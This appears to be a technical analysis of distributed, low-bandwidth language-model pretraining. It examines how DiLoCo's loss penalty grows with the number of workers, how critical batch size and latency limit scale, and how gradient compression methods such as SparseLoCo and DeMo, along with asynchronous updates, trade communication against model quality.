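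Sending fragments may also keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to overlap communication with computation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing it into fragments. Training diverged (the error grew out of control) after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

Even with these savings, training the largest models would require a faster link than a typical home connection. Charles and colleagues simulated plain DiLoCo on a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. For the chips to spend half their time computing, data parallelism would need a link of 324 Gbps. DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps would need 1.7 Gbps, about 28 times a typical home upload speed.

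A more serious gap is that the main Streaming DiLoCo experiments used only two workers. Douillard and colleagues wrote that work on scaling efficiently to more workers, for the same amount of text, was "most needed".

### What eight workers cost

Charles and colleagues, mostly at Google, ran the most careful test. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight workers, tuning the settings for each combination, and then checked the trends on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The workers synchronised every 30 steps. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter regardless of the number of workers, so adding workers did not increase the total compute. This made the test stricter than the original DiLoCo experiment, in which each added worker brought its own batch.

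The table shows how far DiLoCo's final loss was above or below that of data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Loss rises with the number of workers, but less so for larger models. The worker in the one-worker column has no others to synchronise with, but it still makes an outer step every 30 steps, and the momentum in that step helps on its own. An ordinary cluster could use it too, so a comparison with plain data parallelism slightly understates how much splitting the work raises the loss.

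With four workers, the penalty stopped shrinking as models grew past 2.4 billion parameters. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27%.) The penalty may have stopped shrinking because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them. The penalty with eight workers at those two sizes is unknown.

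These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Compute grows with N², because a larger model is also trained on more text, so reducing the loss by 1% takes about 23% more compute. By this conversion, training with eight workers takes 2.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 35 million parameters, 1.4 times as much at 550 million and 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion.

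### From eight workers to ten thousand

Epoch AI interprets the same results to mean that going from one worker to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. Its estimate for 10,000 workers assumes that every further eightfold increase loses another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the total loss is a factor of 1.5^4.4, or about 6.

One can do a similar sum with a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs together:

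loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To keep the loss constant as the number of workers, M, grows, N has to grow by a factor of M^0.118 and compute by M^0.236. Compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.6 for eight workers and nearly 9 for 10,000. So two reasonable readings of the same data already differ by almost half.

The bigger problem is the assumption they share. Charles and colleagues had no data beyond eight workers. A different formula, in which the exponent of N changes in proportion to M, predicted their held-out results better, but it can't sensibly be extended to 10,000 workers. They left open the question of which form of the law is right.

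*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) has since measured DiLoCo with up to 128 workers, again with a fixed amount of text. Its data-parallel runs reached a loss of 2.881 with 178 million parameters and 2.633 with 512 million, and the larger model took about 8.3 times as much compute. The table uses a smooth curve between these two points to roughly convert DiLoCo's losses with the 512-million-parameter model into compute.

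| Workers | Loss | Compute factor implied | Factor by Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.675 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.706 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 2.767 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 2.863 | 7.1 | 2.3 |

Epoch AI's figure is almost exactly right at eight workers but too low by a factor of three at 64, where the compute penalty already exceeds the factor of 6 that Epoch AI expected at 10,000. The model trained by 64 workers was barely better than one that a single cluster could train with an eighth of the compute. *LACCO* (2026) also reports a penalty that grows faster as workers are added, in a model with 134 million parameters, although most settings were not retuned. The loss rose by 0.7% from two workers to four, 2.3% from four to eight and 3.8% from eight to sixteen.

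On this evidence, the factor of 6 looks much too optimistic. However, the models are tiny and use the original recipe, and both matter.

### Why extra workers hurt, and what helps

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that workers drifting apart during their inner steps is only part of the explanation. Another part is that AdamW divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient, so large and small gradients can lead to steps of similar length. Suppose two workers calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. Data parallelism averages them to +1 and takes a step. If each worker first turns its own gradient into a step of standard length, the steps are +1 and −1, and their average is zero. This cancellation happens more often when gradients are noisy, and each worker's gradients get noisier as more workers divide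 the same batch. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds mathematically that several workers produce more noise than one at the same total batch size, even with plain SGD.

To isolate the effect, Belilovsky and colleagues made the workers average their models after every step, which leaves no time to drift. With 64 workers and 178 million parameters, the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 for data parallelism and 3.208 for an exchange every 30 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the single-step runs also used a simpler outer step, but most of the penalty remained. A pool therefore couldn't remove it by buying faster links and synchronising more often. It would have to average the gradients before the optimiser acts on them, which is ordinary data parallelism.

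A better optimiser helps much more. Belilovsky and colleagues compared several that spread the noise more evenly over the parameters. With 96 workers and 512 million parameters, the loss was higher than under data parallelism with the same optimiser by 12% for AdamW, 7.7% for Muon, 4.4% for SOAP and 2.1% for SPlus. The figure for SPlus is low partly because SPlus does relatively badly in a single cluster. A company with a cluster would choose SOAP, which does best there. The loss for 96 workers with SPlus is 3.9% higher than for SOAP in a cluster, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in compute. Epoch AI's rule gives the same factor for 96 workers, though this may be a coincidence.

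Horoi and colleagues improved the merging by adjusting the averaged pseudo-gradient so that a few strong directions no longer dominate it. With 64 workers, this reduced the loss from 2.863 to 2.716. The adjustment also helps a single worker, and relative to that improved baseline, the penalty for using 64 workers is a factor of about 3 instead of 7.

For all four of these optimisers, the penalty at 64 workers was also smaller with 512 million parameters than with 178 million. If this trend continued up to hundreds of billions of parameters, the penalty at 64 workers might become negligible. However, the results for four workers were flat between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue.

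The formulas count workers, not chips, so a pool of 10,000 GPUs in machines of eight has 1,250 workers, and Epoch AI's rule gives a factor of 4 instead of 6. However, nearly all these experiments synchronised every 30 steps, while a pool on slow links would wait for 100 or more. Horoi and colleagues found that going from 30 steps to 240 raised the loss by another 2% with eight workers. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better. But OpenDiLoCo had trouble with 500 steps at 1.1 billion parameters, which suggests that the amount of text processed between exchanges matters too.

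So the factor of 6 is too low for small models with AdamW and may be too high for large models with newer methods. We can say with some confidence that using eight large workers does little harm, and that using the 2023 recipe with hundreds of small ones would be a serious mistake.

### Why more workers eventually stop helping

Even with perfect merging, adding workers to a pool would eventually bring little benefit, because a larger batch hardly improves the gradient beyond roughly the critical batch size.

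*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses it to describe a trade-off between time and compute. Let S be the smallest possible number of steps to reach a given loss, which would take enormous batches, and E the smallest possible amount of text, which would take tiny ones. For a batch of size B:

steps = S × (1 + B_crit / B)

text processed = E × (1 + B / B_crit)

At the critical size, training takes 2S steps and 2E of text, twice the minimum of each. At ten times that size, the steps fall to 1.1S, but the text rises to 11E. A developer who uses ten times as many chips in this way therefore finishes about 1.8 times as fast but uses 5.5 times as much computation.

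*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that the critical batch size grows with the length of training but, past a certain point, not with the width of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the resulting formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 35 million tokens per batch. DeepSeek used 63 million, so the formula seems to give the right order of magnitude even far outside the range of its data.

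A batch of 35 million tokens split among 10,000 workers gives each one 3,500 tokens per step, less than one of DeepSeek's sequences of about 4,000. With a pool that large, either each worker has almost nothing to do between updates or the batch goes well past the critical size.

DiLoCo loosens this limit. Charles and colleagues found that it works best with larger batches than data parallelism does, and that the best total batch grows with M^0.34, where M is the number of workers. Eight workers can therefore use twice the batch of one, and 10,000 could use 23 times as much if the trend held that far. But each of the 10,000 would then have less than a four-hundredth of the batch a single worker would use.

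The original DiLoCo experiment showed diminishing returns from adding workers. When every worker took the same number of steps, perplexity fell from 16.23 with one worker to 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with sixteen. With 64 workers, which used four times as much compute as sixteen, it was 14.96. The batch size may not be the only reason, since a model of 150 million parameters may have had little left to learn.

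### The same limit inside a single cluster

Large clusters have a version of this problem too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month training run can't use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Finishing a larger run in the same time takes more chips, and unless the batch grows fast enough, each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Eventually, moving the numbers takes longer than multiplying them. In 2024 the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected the growth in training compute to reach the limit in around three years.

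A developer could go further by accepting idle chips, but only up to a "latency wall". A run on 20 tokens per parameter takes 20N/B steps. In each step, signals have to cross between chips about four times per layer, one after another. For the run to finish in time t:

N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × layers × latency)

For a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the full calculation. This maximum and the point at which efficiency starts to fall both depend heavily on the batch size. If the batch size can grow as fast as the 0.47 exponent implies, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

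No pool is close to these limits. The largest pooled pretraining runs in Epoch AI's 2025 survey used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of the lower limit. The limits are more relevant to linked data centres. In the formula, doubling B doubles the largest possible N, which quadruples the compute. If eight sites running DiLoCo can use twice the batch size of one site, they would reach the latency wall at four times the compute, while losing a factor of perhaps 1.25 to 1.5 in efficiency. That trade-off is worthwhile for a company that already owns eight enormous sites.

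### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure the penalty for using a large pool by training the same 10-billion-parameter model with 8, 64 and 512 workers. Each run would use the same total amount of text and the best optimiser for that case, and the workers would synchronise every 100 steps or more. Data-parallel runs at several smaller sizes, also with the best optimiser available, would let researchers convert each run's loss into an equivalent amount of compute. A second series at 1 billion parameters would show whether the penalty is still shrinking as models grow.

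One cluster can simulate all 512 workers, without volunteers or slow links, because the merged model is the same whether the workers are on different continents or in the same building. With 200 billion tokens, each large run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what INTELLECT-1 used. Epoch AI's rule predicts a factor of 3.4 at 512 workers. A measured factor below 2 would make large pools of small machines look much more plausible, while one above 10 would make the method useful mainly to organisations with a few large sites.

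## Compressing what is sent

Even if workers exchange results only once every 100 steps, an ordinary exchange contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 32 bits each, that is 288 gigabytes, which would take almost 11 hours to upload over a 60 Mbps home connection. Gradient compression makes the message smaller. Workers can send fewer bits per number, leave out most of the numbers, or replace a large table of numbers with a few small ones. The strongest methods shrink each upload more than a hundredfold. With some compression methods, however, downloads grow with every worker that joins.

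### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels and sends only the level's code. Eight bits allow 256 levels, 4 bits allow 16, 2 bits allow 4 and 1 bit allows 2. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits and Streaming DiLoCo used 4, which cuts traffic by factors of 4 and 8 compared with sending 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives factors of 2 to 4 for the same two settings, which is correct if the comparison is with 16-bit numbers. Published compression ratios often differ only because they use different baselines.

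The placement of the levels matters a great deal when there are few of them. Suppose a worker has to send −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 using 2 bits each. Four evenly spaced levels from −3 to 3 would be −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the small numbers would become −1, −1, 1 and 1, five to ten times too large. The levels −0.15, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 would reproduce three of the numbers exactly and the other two to within 0.05.

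*MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared evenly spaced levels with levels fitted to the numbers being sent, using a model with 416 million parameters trained by eight workers that synchronised every 30 steps. Neither method did measurable harm at 8 or 4 bits per number. At 2 bits, the fitted levels still worked well, but the evenly spaced ones made the model much worse. One bit seems to be too few. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), the loss was 2.70 with 2 bits, the same as with 32, but 4.79 with 1 bit, which corresponds to a perplexity of 120 instead of 15. Epoch AI mentions other experiments with 1-bit updates but says nobody has shown that they work at scale.

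Quantised numbers also need a different kind of all-reduce. In a ring, each worker unpacks the piece it receives, adds its own numbers and rounds the result again, so errors build up with every hop. Thérien and colleagues instead had each worker send every piece directly to the worker responsible for adding it up. That worker rounds the total once and sends it to the others. This method generates the same traffic as a ring.

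Cutting each number from 32 bits to 2 makes the message 16 times smaller, and quantisation can't shrink it much more. To go further, workers have to leave some numbers out.

### Sending only some of the numbers

In top-k sparsification, each worker sends only the k entries of its gradient with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. In random-k sparsification, it sends k entries chosen at random. Workers that start from the same random seed choose the same entries, so they don't need to send positions.

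Top-k biases training because an entry that is always small never gets sent, even if it always points the same way. For example, a model might have two parameters, A and B, where A's gradient is noise that alternates between 1 and −1 and B's is a steady 0.3. If the worker sends only the larger entry, it sends A every time. A goes back and forth and B never moves, although B is the only parameter that training should change. Random-k avoids this bias if the worker scales up what it sends to make up for what it leaves out, but the result is very noisy.

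Error feedback corrects the bias by saving whatever the worker did not send and adding it to the next gradient. With g for the new gradient and e for the saved remainder:

sent = Top-k(g + e)

e ← g + e − sent

| Step | New gradient (A, B) | With remainder added | Sent | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0.3 | A: 1 | 0, 0.3 |
| 2 | −1, 0.3 | −1, 0.6 | A: −1 | 0, 0.6 |
| 3 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0.9 | A: 1 | 0, 0.9 |
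| 4 | −1, 0.3 | −1, 1.2 | B: 1.2 | −1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 | B: 0.3 | 0, 0 |

After five steps, the worker has sent a total of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, exactly the sums of their gradients, even though it sent only one number per step.

The drawback is delay, since B's first three contributions arrived all at once, after the model had changed. *SCAPE* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this delay particularly affects AdamW. When a 345-million-parameter model switched to sending only the top 10% of values partway through training, its loss quickly rose above that of an uncompressed run and recovered slowly. The paper attributes this to large, outdated values suddenly entering AdamW's running averages. AdamS, a related optimiser that calculates its step sizes from smoother numbers, had a much smaller gap between the compressed and uncompressed runs.

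Error feedback also takes memory, since the remainder has one entry per parameter. For 72 billion parameters at 32 bits, that is another 288 gigabytes per worker. Lidin and colleagues moved the remainder off the GPUs between exchanges and brought it back for each one.

### Replacing a large table with two thin ones

The gradient of a layer is usually a large table, or matrix, and many of its rows are roughly combinations of a few patterns. Low-rank compression sends the patterns and the amount of each in every row. It approximates a gradient G with m rows and n columns as the product of two thin matrices, P and Q, with r columns each:

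G ≈ P × Qᵀ

compression ratio = (m × n) / (r × (m + n))

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. With r = 32, the thin matrices have 262,144 between them, or 64 times fewer.

In PowerSGD, which Thijs Vogels and colleagues published in 2019, all workers multiply their gradients by the same small matrix Q and average the results to get P. They then use P to calculate a new Q and average that too. Both averaging steps are ordinary all-reduces of small matrices, so adding workers hardly changes how much each one sends or receives.

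PowerSGD has not done especially well in language-model pretraining, though. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) tried it on a model with 300 million parameters. Values of r below 16 did substantial harm, and training often became unstable or diverged unless the first 1,000 steps were uncompressed. They settled on r = 32, which compressed the gradients about 26 times and produced a model about as good as one trained with DiLoCo. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) is more favourable and recommends using PowerSGD to compress 32 to 64 times on links of at least 1 Gbps. According to that paper, no single method can compress more than about 64 times without loss of quality. A 200 Mbps link needs roughly ten times more compression, so workers on such links also have to synchronise less often.

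### DeMo

DeMo, or "decoupled momentum", comes from Nous Research. Its workers exchange data at every step, but they send parts of their momentum, the fading sum of past gradients, instead of the gradients themselves. In each step, a worker:

1. adds its new gradient G to its own momentum: M ← βM + G;
2. cuts M into blocks of 64 × 64 entries and rewrites each as a sum of wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform familiar from JPEG images;
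3. sends the k largest of the block's 4,096 wave coefficients;
4. subtracts some or all of what it sent from M.

The workers add up the coefficients, turn them back into ordinary entries and move each parameter a fixed distance up or down according to the sign of its entry. What a worker doesn't send stays in its momentum, so DeMo gets error feedback without extra memory. The wave patterns help because each coefficient affects a whole block of parameters instead of the single one an ordinary entry would change.

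Peng and colleagues trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With k = 8, each GPU sent 7.5 megabytes per step for the smaller model, compared with 637 for ordinary training with AdamW, and the model did as well or better on three benchmarks. Each GPU sent 512 times fewer values but only 85 times less data, which implies that each value took up about 12 bytes with its position, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary gradient entry.

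AdamW did not have its best settings in that comparison. When Peng and colleagues tuned both methods carefully in a shorter test, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps. Sarfi and colleagues found a large gap at 512 million parameters, with a loss of 2.83 for DeMo and 2.69 for AdamW.

### SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues, several of them at Covenant AI, combined top-k, 2-bit quantisation and error feedback with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. One round of their method, SparseLoCo, begins like DiLoCo, with each worker m copying the shared model θ and taking H inner steps with AdamW. Then:

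1. The worker computes its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
2. It adds the saved remainder, slightly faded: aₘ = βeₘ + Δₘ, with β = 0.95.
3. It picks the k largest entries in each block of 4,096 and quantises them: sₘ = Q(Top-k(aₘ)).
4. It saves the rest, including the rounding error: eₘ ← aₘ − sₘ.
5. All workers average what they sent: s = (s₁ + … + s_M) / M.
6. Each worker updates its copy of the shared model: θ ← θ − αs.

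The quantiser Q centres the chosen values on their mean and divides the range from six standard deviations below the mean to six above it into four equal bins. It replaces each value with the average of the values in its bin.

Unlike DiLoCo, SparseLoCo has no momentum in the outer step. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that the workers send until these outweigh all the others. The saved remainder can replace the momentum, because it is also a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo worker its own momentum and repeatedly removed the largest 25% of the momentum's entries, as top-k would. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without outer momentum.

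The main comparison used a 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion tokens, eight workers and H = 15. The last column is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Values sent | Size of a message | Exchanges | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism (AdamW) | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 | 84 GB |
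| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 2.83 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 | 0.9 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 | 2.8 GB |

SparseLoCo almost matched data parallelism while sending nearly 900 times less data. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times more data than SparseLoCo. Raising the share of entries sent to 25% increased SparseLoCo's loss to 2.77, because a worker that sends nearly everything has hardly any remainder left to act as momentum. Choosing the largest entries also matters. When workers sent a random 3.12% instead, the loss was 2.98.

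The method also worked on a small mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters, where it reached a loss of 2.741, compared with 2.739 for data parallelism and 2.803 for DiLoCo. It can also send the model in pieces, as Streaming DiLoCo does. Sending a 1-billion-parameter model in three pieces cut peak traffic by a factor of three without raising the loss.

### A 146-fold saving on the upload

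Covenant AI used SparseLoCo for its 72-billion-parameter run, with k = 64 and 30 inner steps per round. For each block of 4,096 values:

- uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- ratio: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Each value takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, enough to distinguish 4,096 positions, so positions make up six-sevenths of the message. Workers could in theory encode positions in about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the compression ratio to 219. Sarfi and colleagues wrote an encoder that comes close to such theoretical limits and say it takes negligible time. Lidin and colleagues found that this kind of encoding noticeably slowed the system, so they kept the 12-bit positions.

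A whole update takes 1.97 gigabytes, instead of 288 in 32-bit numbers. It would be 73 times smaller than an update sent in 16-bit numbers, and 37 times smaller than one sent in the 8-bit numbers INTELLECT-1 used. Workers also exchange updates only every 30 steps, so each uploads about 4,400 times less data than if it sent a 32-bit gradient at every step.

### Downloads grow with the pool

In an ordinary ring all-reduce, a piece of the gradient stays the same size as workers add their numbers to it. A sparse update can grow as workers add to it, because each worker picks different positions. *Near-Optimal Sparse Allreduce for Distributed Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example with a million parameters, where each worker sends 10,000 values. The combined update can have 20,000 values with two workers, 40,000 with four, and 640,000 with 64, at which point most of the saving is gone.

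SparseLoCo's workers therefore don't add updates along the way. In Covenant AI's run, each worker uploaded its update once to commercial cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. Uploads stay small however many workers there are, which suits home connections with slow uploads. But each of M workers has to download M − 1 updates:

- 20 workers: 19 × 1.97 GB ≈ 37 GB per round
- 1,000 workers: 999 × 1.97 GB ≈ 2,000 GB per round

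At 500 Mbps, the first download takes 10 minutes and the second takes almost 9 hours. A round of Covenant AI's run had 20 minutes of computation. To download 2,000 gigabytes in that time, each of the 1,000 workers would need a 13 Gbps connection.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with links limited to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. At 110 Mbps, the upload alone would take 143 seconds. The figures are consistent only if the links were faster or much of the transfer happened outside the measured pause.

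With an uncompressed ring all-reduce, each worker would download about 576 gigabytes regardless of the size of the pool. SparseLoCo at this setting therefore reduces downloads only up to about 290 workers, and with 1,000, each worker downloads more than three times as much as it would without compression. Sending every value at 2 bits takes 34 gigabytes each way with 20 workers, so the download is slightly smaller than SparseLoCo's 37 gigabytes, but the upload is 17 times larger. Thérien and colleagues also prefer 2-bit quantisation to sending the top 5 to 10% of values, because a sparse update must include the positions of its values, which makes it larger.

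Epoch AI estimates that sending a quarter of the values at 4 bits would cut INTELLECT-1's traffic by a factor of eight. But the positions of those values must also be sent, which takes at least 3.2 more bits for each one and reduces the saving on uploads to at most a factor of 4.4. Each of INTELLECT-1's 14 workers would also have to download 13 separate updates, more data in total than with the original 8-bit all-reduce. Covenant AI's much sparser setting would still cut those downloads about fivefold, so Epoch AI's conclusion can hold, but with a different setting from the one in its example.

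*A Distributed Synchronous SGD Algorithm with Global Top-k Sparsification* (2019) noted that the benefit of top-k shrinks as more workers join, and proposed keeping only the largest entries of the combined update. Peng and colleagues likewise say that DeMo is meant for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large worker.

There are several ways to limit this growth. A central server could add up all the updates and send back one result, which at 4 bits would be 36 gigabytes regardless of the number of workers. However, the server would need an enormous connection, and everyone would have to trust it. In Zheng and colleagues' method, each worker chooses the positions for its own part of the model, and everyone uses them at the next step, so all updates have the same positions and add up normally. *SPICE* (2026) has each worker exchange sparse updates with only half of the others.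 Going from 8 to 128 workers raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter model by only 1.3%, but at a fixed sparsity each worker's traffic still grows in proportion to the number of workers.

### What compression and rare exchanges cost together

The two savings interfere with each other. The longer workers train alone, the more entries of the pseudo-gradient matter, so workers have to send a larger share of them. The table gives Sarfi and colleagues' results for the 512-million-parameter model at whichever sparsity worked best. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69 with this model and 2.91 with a 178-million-parameter model; the larger model took about 8.3 times as much compute. The last column converts SparseLoCo's loss into a rough compute penalty, using a smooth curve between those two points.

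| Steps between exchanges | Workers | DiLoCo loss | SparseLoCo loss | Values sent | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3.12% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 32 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 3.12% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 12.5% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 32 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 6.25% | 6 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.87 | 2.82 | 25% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 12.5% | over 8 |

With eight workers, sending 25% of the values every 100 steps takes slightly more values per training step than sending 3.12% every 15 steps, and it produces a clearly worse model. So beyond a certain point, waiting longer between exchanges saves little data if the goal is the best possible model. SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo in every row, but its penalty also grows with the number of workers, so compression doesn't remove the problem of large pools.

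Covenant AI sent 1.56% of the values every 30 steps, with at most 20 workers. The most similar tests, with 16 workers and 512 million parameters, gave a loss of 2.76 when workers sent updates every 15 steps and 2.92 when they sent them every 50. At 50 steps, the model was no better than a data-parallel one a third of its size. The penalty may be much smaller for a larger model. With 2 billion parameters, 16 workers and updates every 50 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for data parallelism. That gap corresponds to roughly 20% more compute. But those workers sent 6.25% of the values, four times Covenant AI's share.

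MuLoCo improves DiLoCo by replacing AdamW with Muon as the inner optimiser. Muon evens out the strength of each update across the different directions in a weight matrix, which makes the workers' updates agree better, so less is lost when they are averaged. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Thérien and colleagues reported that error feedback let them compress updates to 2 bits with almost no loss in performance, and that MuLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending one-eighth as much data. Top-k compression worked less well, and MuLoCo got rapidly worse as the workers sent fewer values, even with error feedback. This fits Sarfi and colleagues' explanation, because MuLoCo keeps the outer momentum that SparseLoCo removes.

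The February 2026 version extends the tests to 15 billion parameters. With 16 workers, MuLoCo matched data-parallel AdamW on benchmarks and came close to MuLoCo with a single worker. The penalty for using 16 workers shrank as models grew, which is encouraging for even larger runs. But AdamW is a rather weak baseline, since a company with a cluster could use Muon too. The workers in these larger tests also sent their updates uncompressed.

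The next table lists the largest comparison with a suitable baseline for each method.

| Method | Exchange every | Parameters | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4 bits | 100 steps | 1 billion | 2 | same loss as data parallelism |
| MuLoCo, 2 bits | 30 steps | 416 million | 8 | almost the same as uncompressed |
| MuLoCo, uncompressed | 30 steps | 15 billion | 16 | matches AdamW on benchmarks |
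| DeMo | step | 1 billion | 64 GPUs | matches AdamW on benchmarks |
| SCAPE, top 1% | step | 500 million | 32 GPUs | loss close to AdamW |
| SparseLoCo, top 6.25% | 50 steps | 2 billion | 16 | loss 0.9% above data parallelism |

Developers have used some of these methods on much larger models. Nous Research trained its 40-billion-parameter model with DeMo, and Epoch AI cites CocktailSGD, which combines quantisation with sparsification, for fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion parameters. Neither these runs nor Covenant AI's show how much the compression reduced model quality. Sarfi and colleagues say that training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in a cluster would be too expensive. A cheaper test would be to train a 10-billion-parameter model with Covenant AI's exact settings and compare it with a data-parallel run.

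## Training without waiting for slow or failed sites

Sending smaller messages less often doesn't reduce the wait for a late worker. In both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, the workers merge their results at a fixed point, and the next round can't start until the last result has arrived. Suppose workers A, B and C take 10, 15 and 25 minutes to complete the same number of inner steps, and exchanges take no time. The table compares a synchronous run with an asynchronous one, in which each worker adds its update to the shared model as soon as it finishes, then starts again from the updated model. The last column counts the updates that reached the shared model while the worker was busy.

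| Time | Synchronous run | Asynchronous run | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | A finishes and waits | A's first update makes version 1 | 0 |
| 15 min | B finishes and waits | B's first update makes version 2 | 1 |
| 20 min | A and B wait | A's second update makes version 3 | 1 |
| 25 min | C finishes and all three merge into version 1 | C's first update makes version 4 | 3 |
| 30 min | All three compute | A's third update makes version 5 | 1 |
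| 30 min | All three compute | B's second update makes version 6 | 3 |

The synchronous run goes only as fast as C. In two and a half hours it merges 18 updates, and its machines spend a third of their time waiting. The asynchronous run merges 31 updates in the same period.

If the differences in speed are steady, an organiser can give slower workers less to do. When A takes 150 inner steps, B 100 and C 60, all three finish together. This doesn't help when a machine stalls without warning, and stalls become routine as a pool grows. If each worker has a 1% chance of stalling in any round, a stall interrupts 8% of rounds with eight workers, 63% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

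### Why old updates do harm

The last column of the table shows each update's staleness, which is the number of updates the shared model has received since the worker took the copy it used to compute that update. C's first update has a staleness of 3, so C computed it for a version of the model that three other updates had already changed.

Suppose a model has a single parameter whose best value is 0. The shared value is 10, and each worker's update covers 60% of the distance from its own starting point to 0. Four workers that all start at 10 will each send −6. The first update brings the shared value to 4, the second to −2, the third to −8 and the fourth to −14, which is farther from 0 than where it started. If the workers had waited and averaged their updates, the value would have moved once, to 4.

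For this simple case one can calculate how large the updates can be before training diverges. As a fraction of the distance to the best value, and with a constant staleness s, each update has to stay below

2 × sin(π / (4s + 2))

The limit is 2 for fresh updates, 1 at a staleness of 1, 0.45 at 3 and 0.15 at 10. With M equally fast workers, every update has a staleness of M − 1, so updates in a large pool must be very small. This need not slow training, because M small updates arrive in the time a synchronous run takes to make one large update. Real models tolerate stale updates less well, because their parameters interact and staleness varies from one update to the next.

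The oldest remedy is to give late updates less weight. In 2016, Wei Zhang, Suyog Gupta and colleagues proposed dividing the learning rate by the staleness, which roughly matches the formula above. C's first update would count a third as much as a fresh one. The drawback is that C works as long as everyone else but has less influence on the model, which matters if C holds data that the others lack.

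In 2024, Bo Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined asynchronous updates with DiLoCo's long stretches of inner steps. Their first attempts at this asynchronous local SGD made less progress per update than the synchronous version, mainly because of the momentum in the outer step. Momentum is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients, so a stale one harms later updates as well as the one in which it arrives. Liu and colleagues therefore refreshed the momentum only after several pseudo-gradients had come in, and took plain gradient steps in between. They also matched each worker's number of inner steps to its speed. With models of up to 150 million parameters, the revised method matched synchronous training per update and took much less time.

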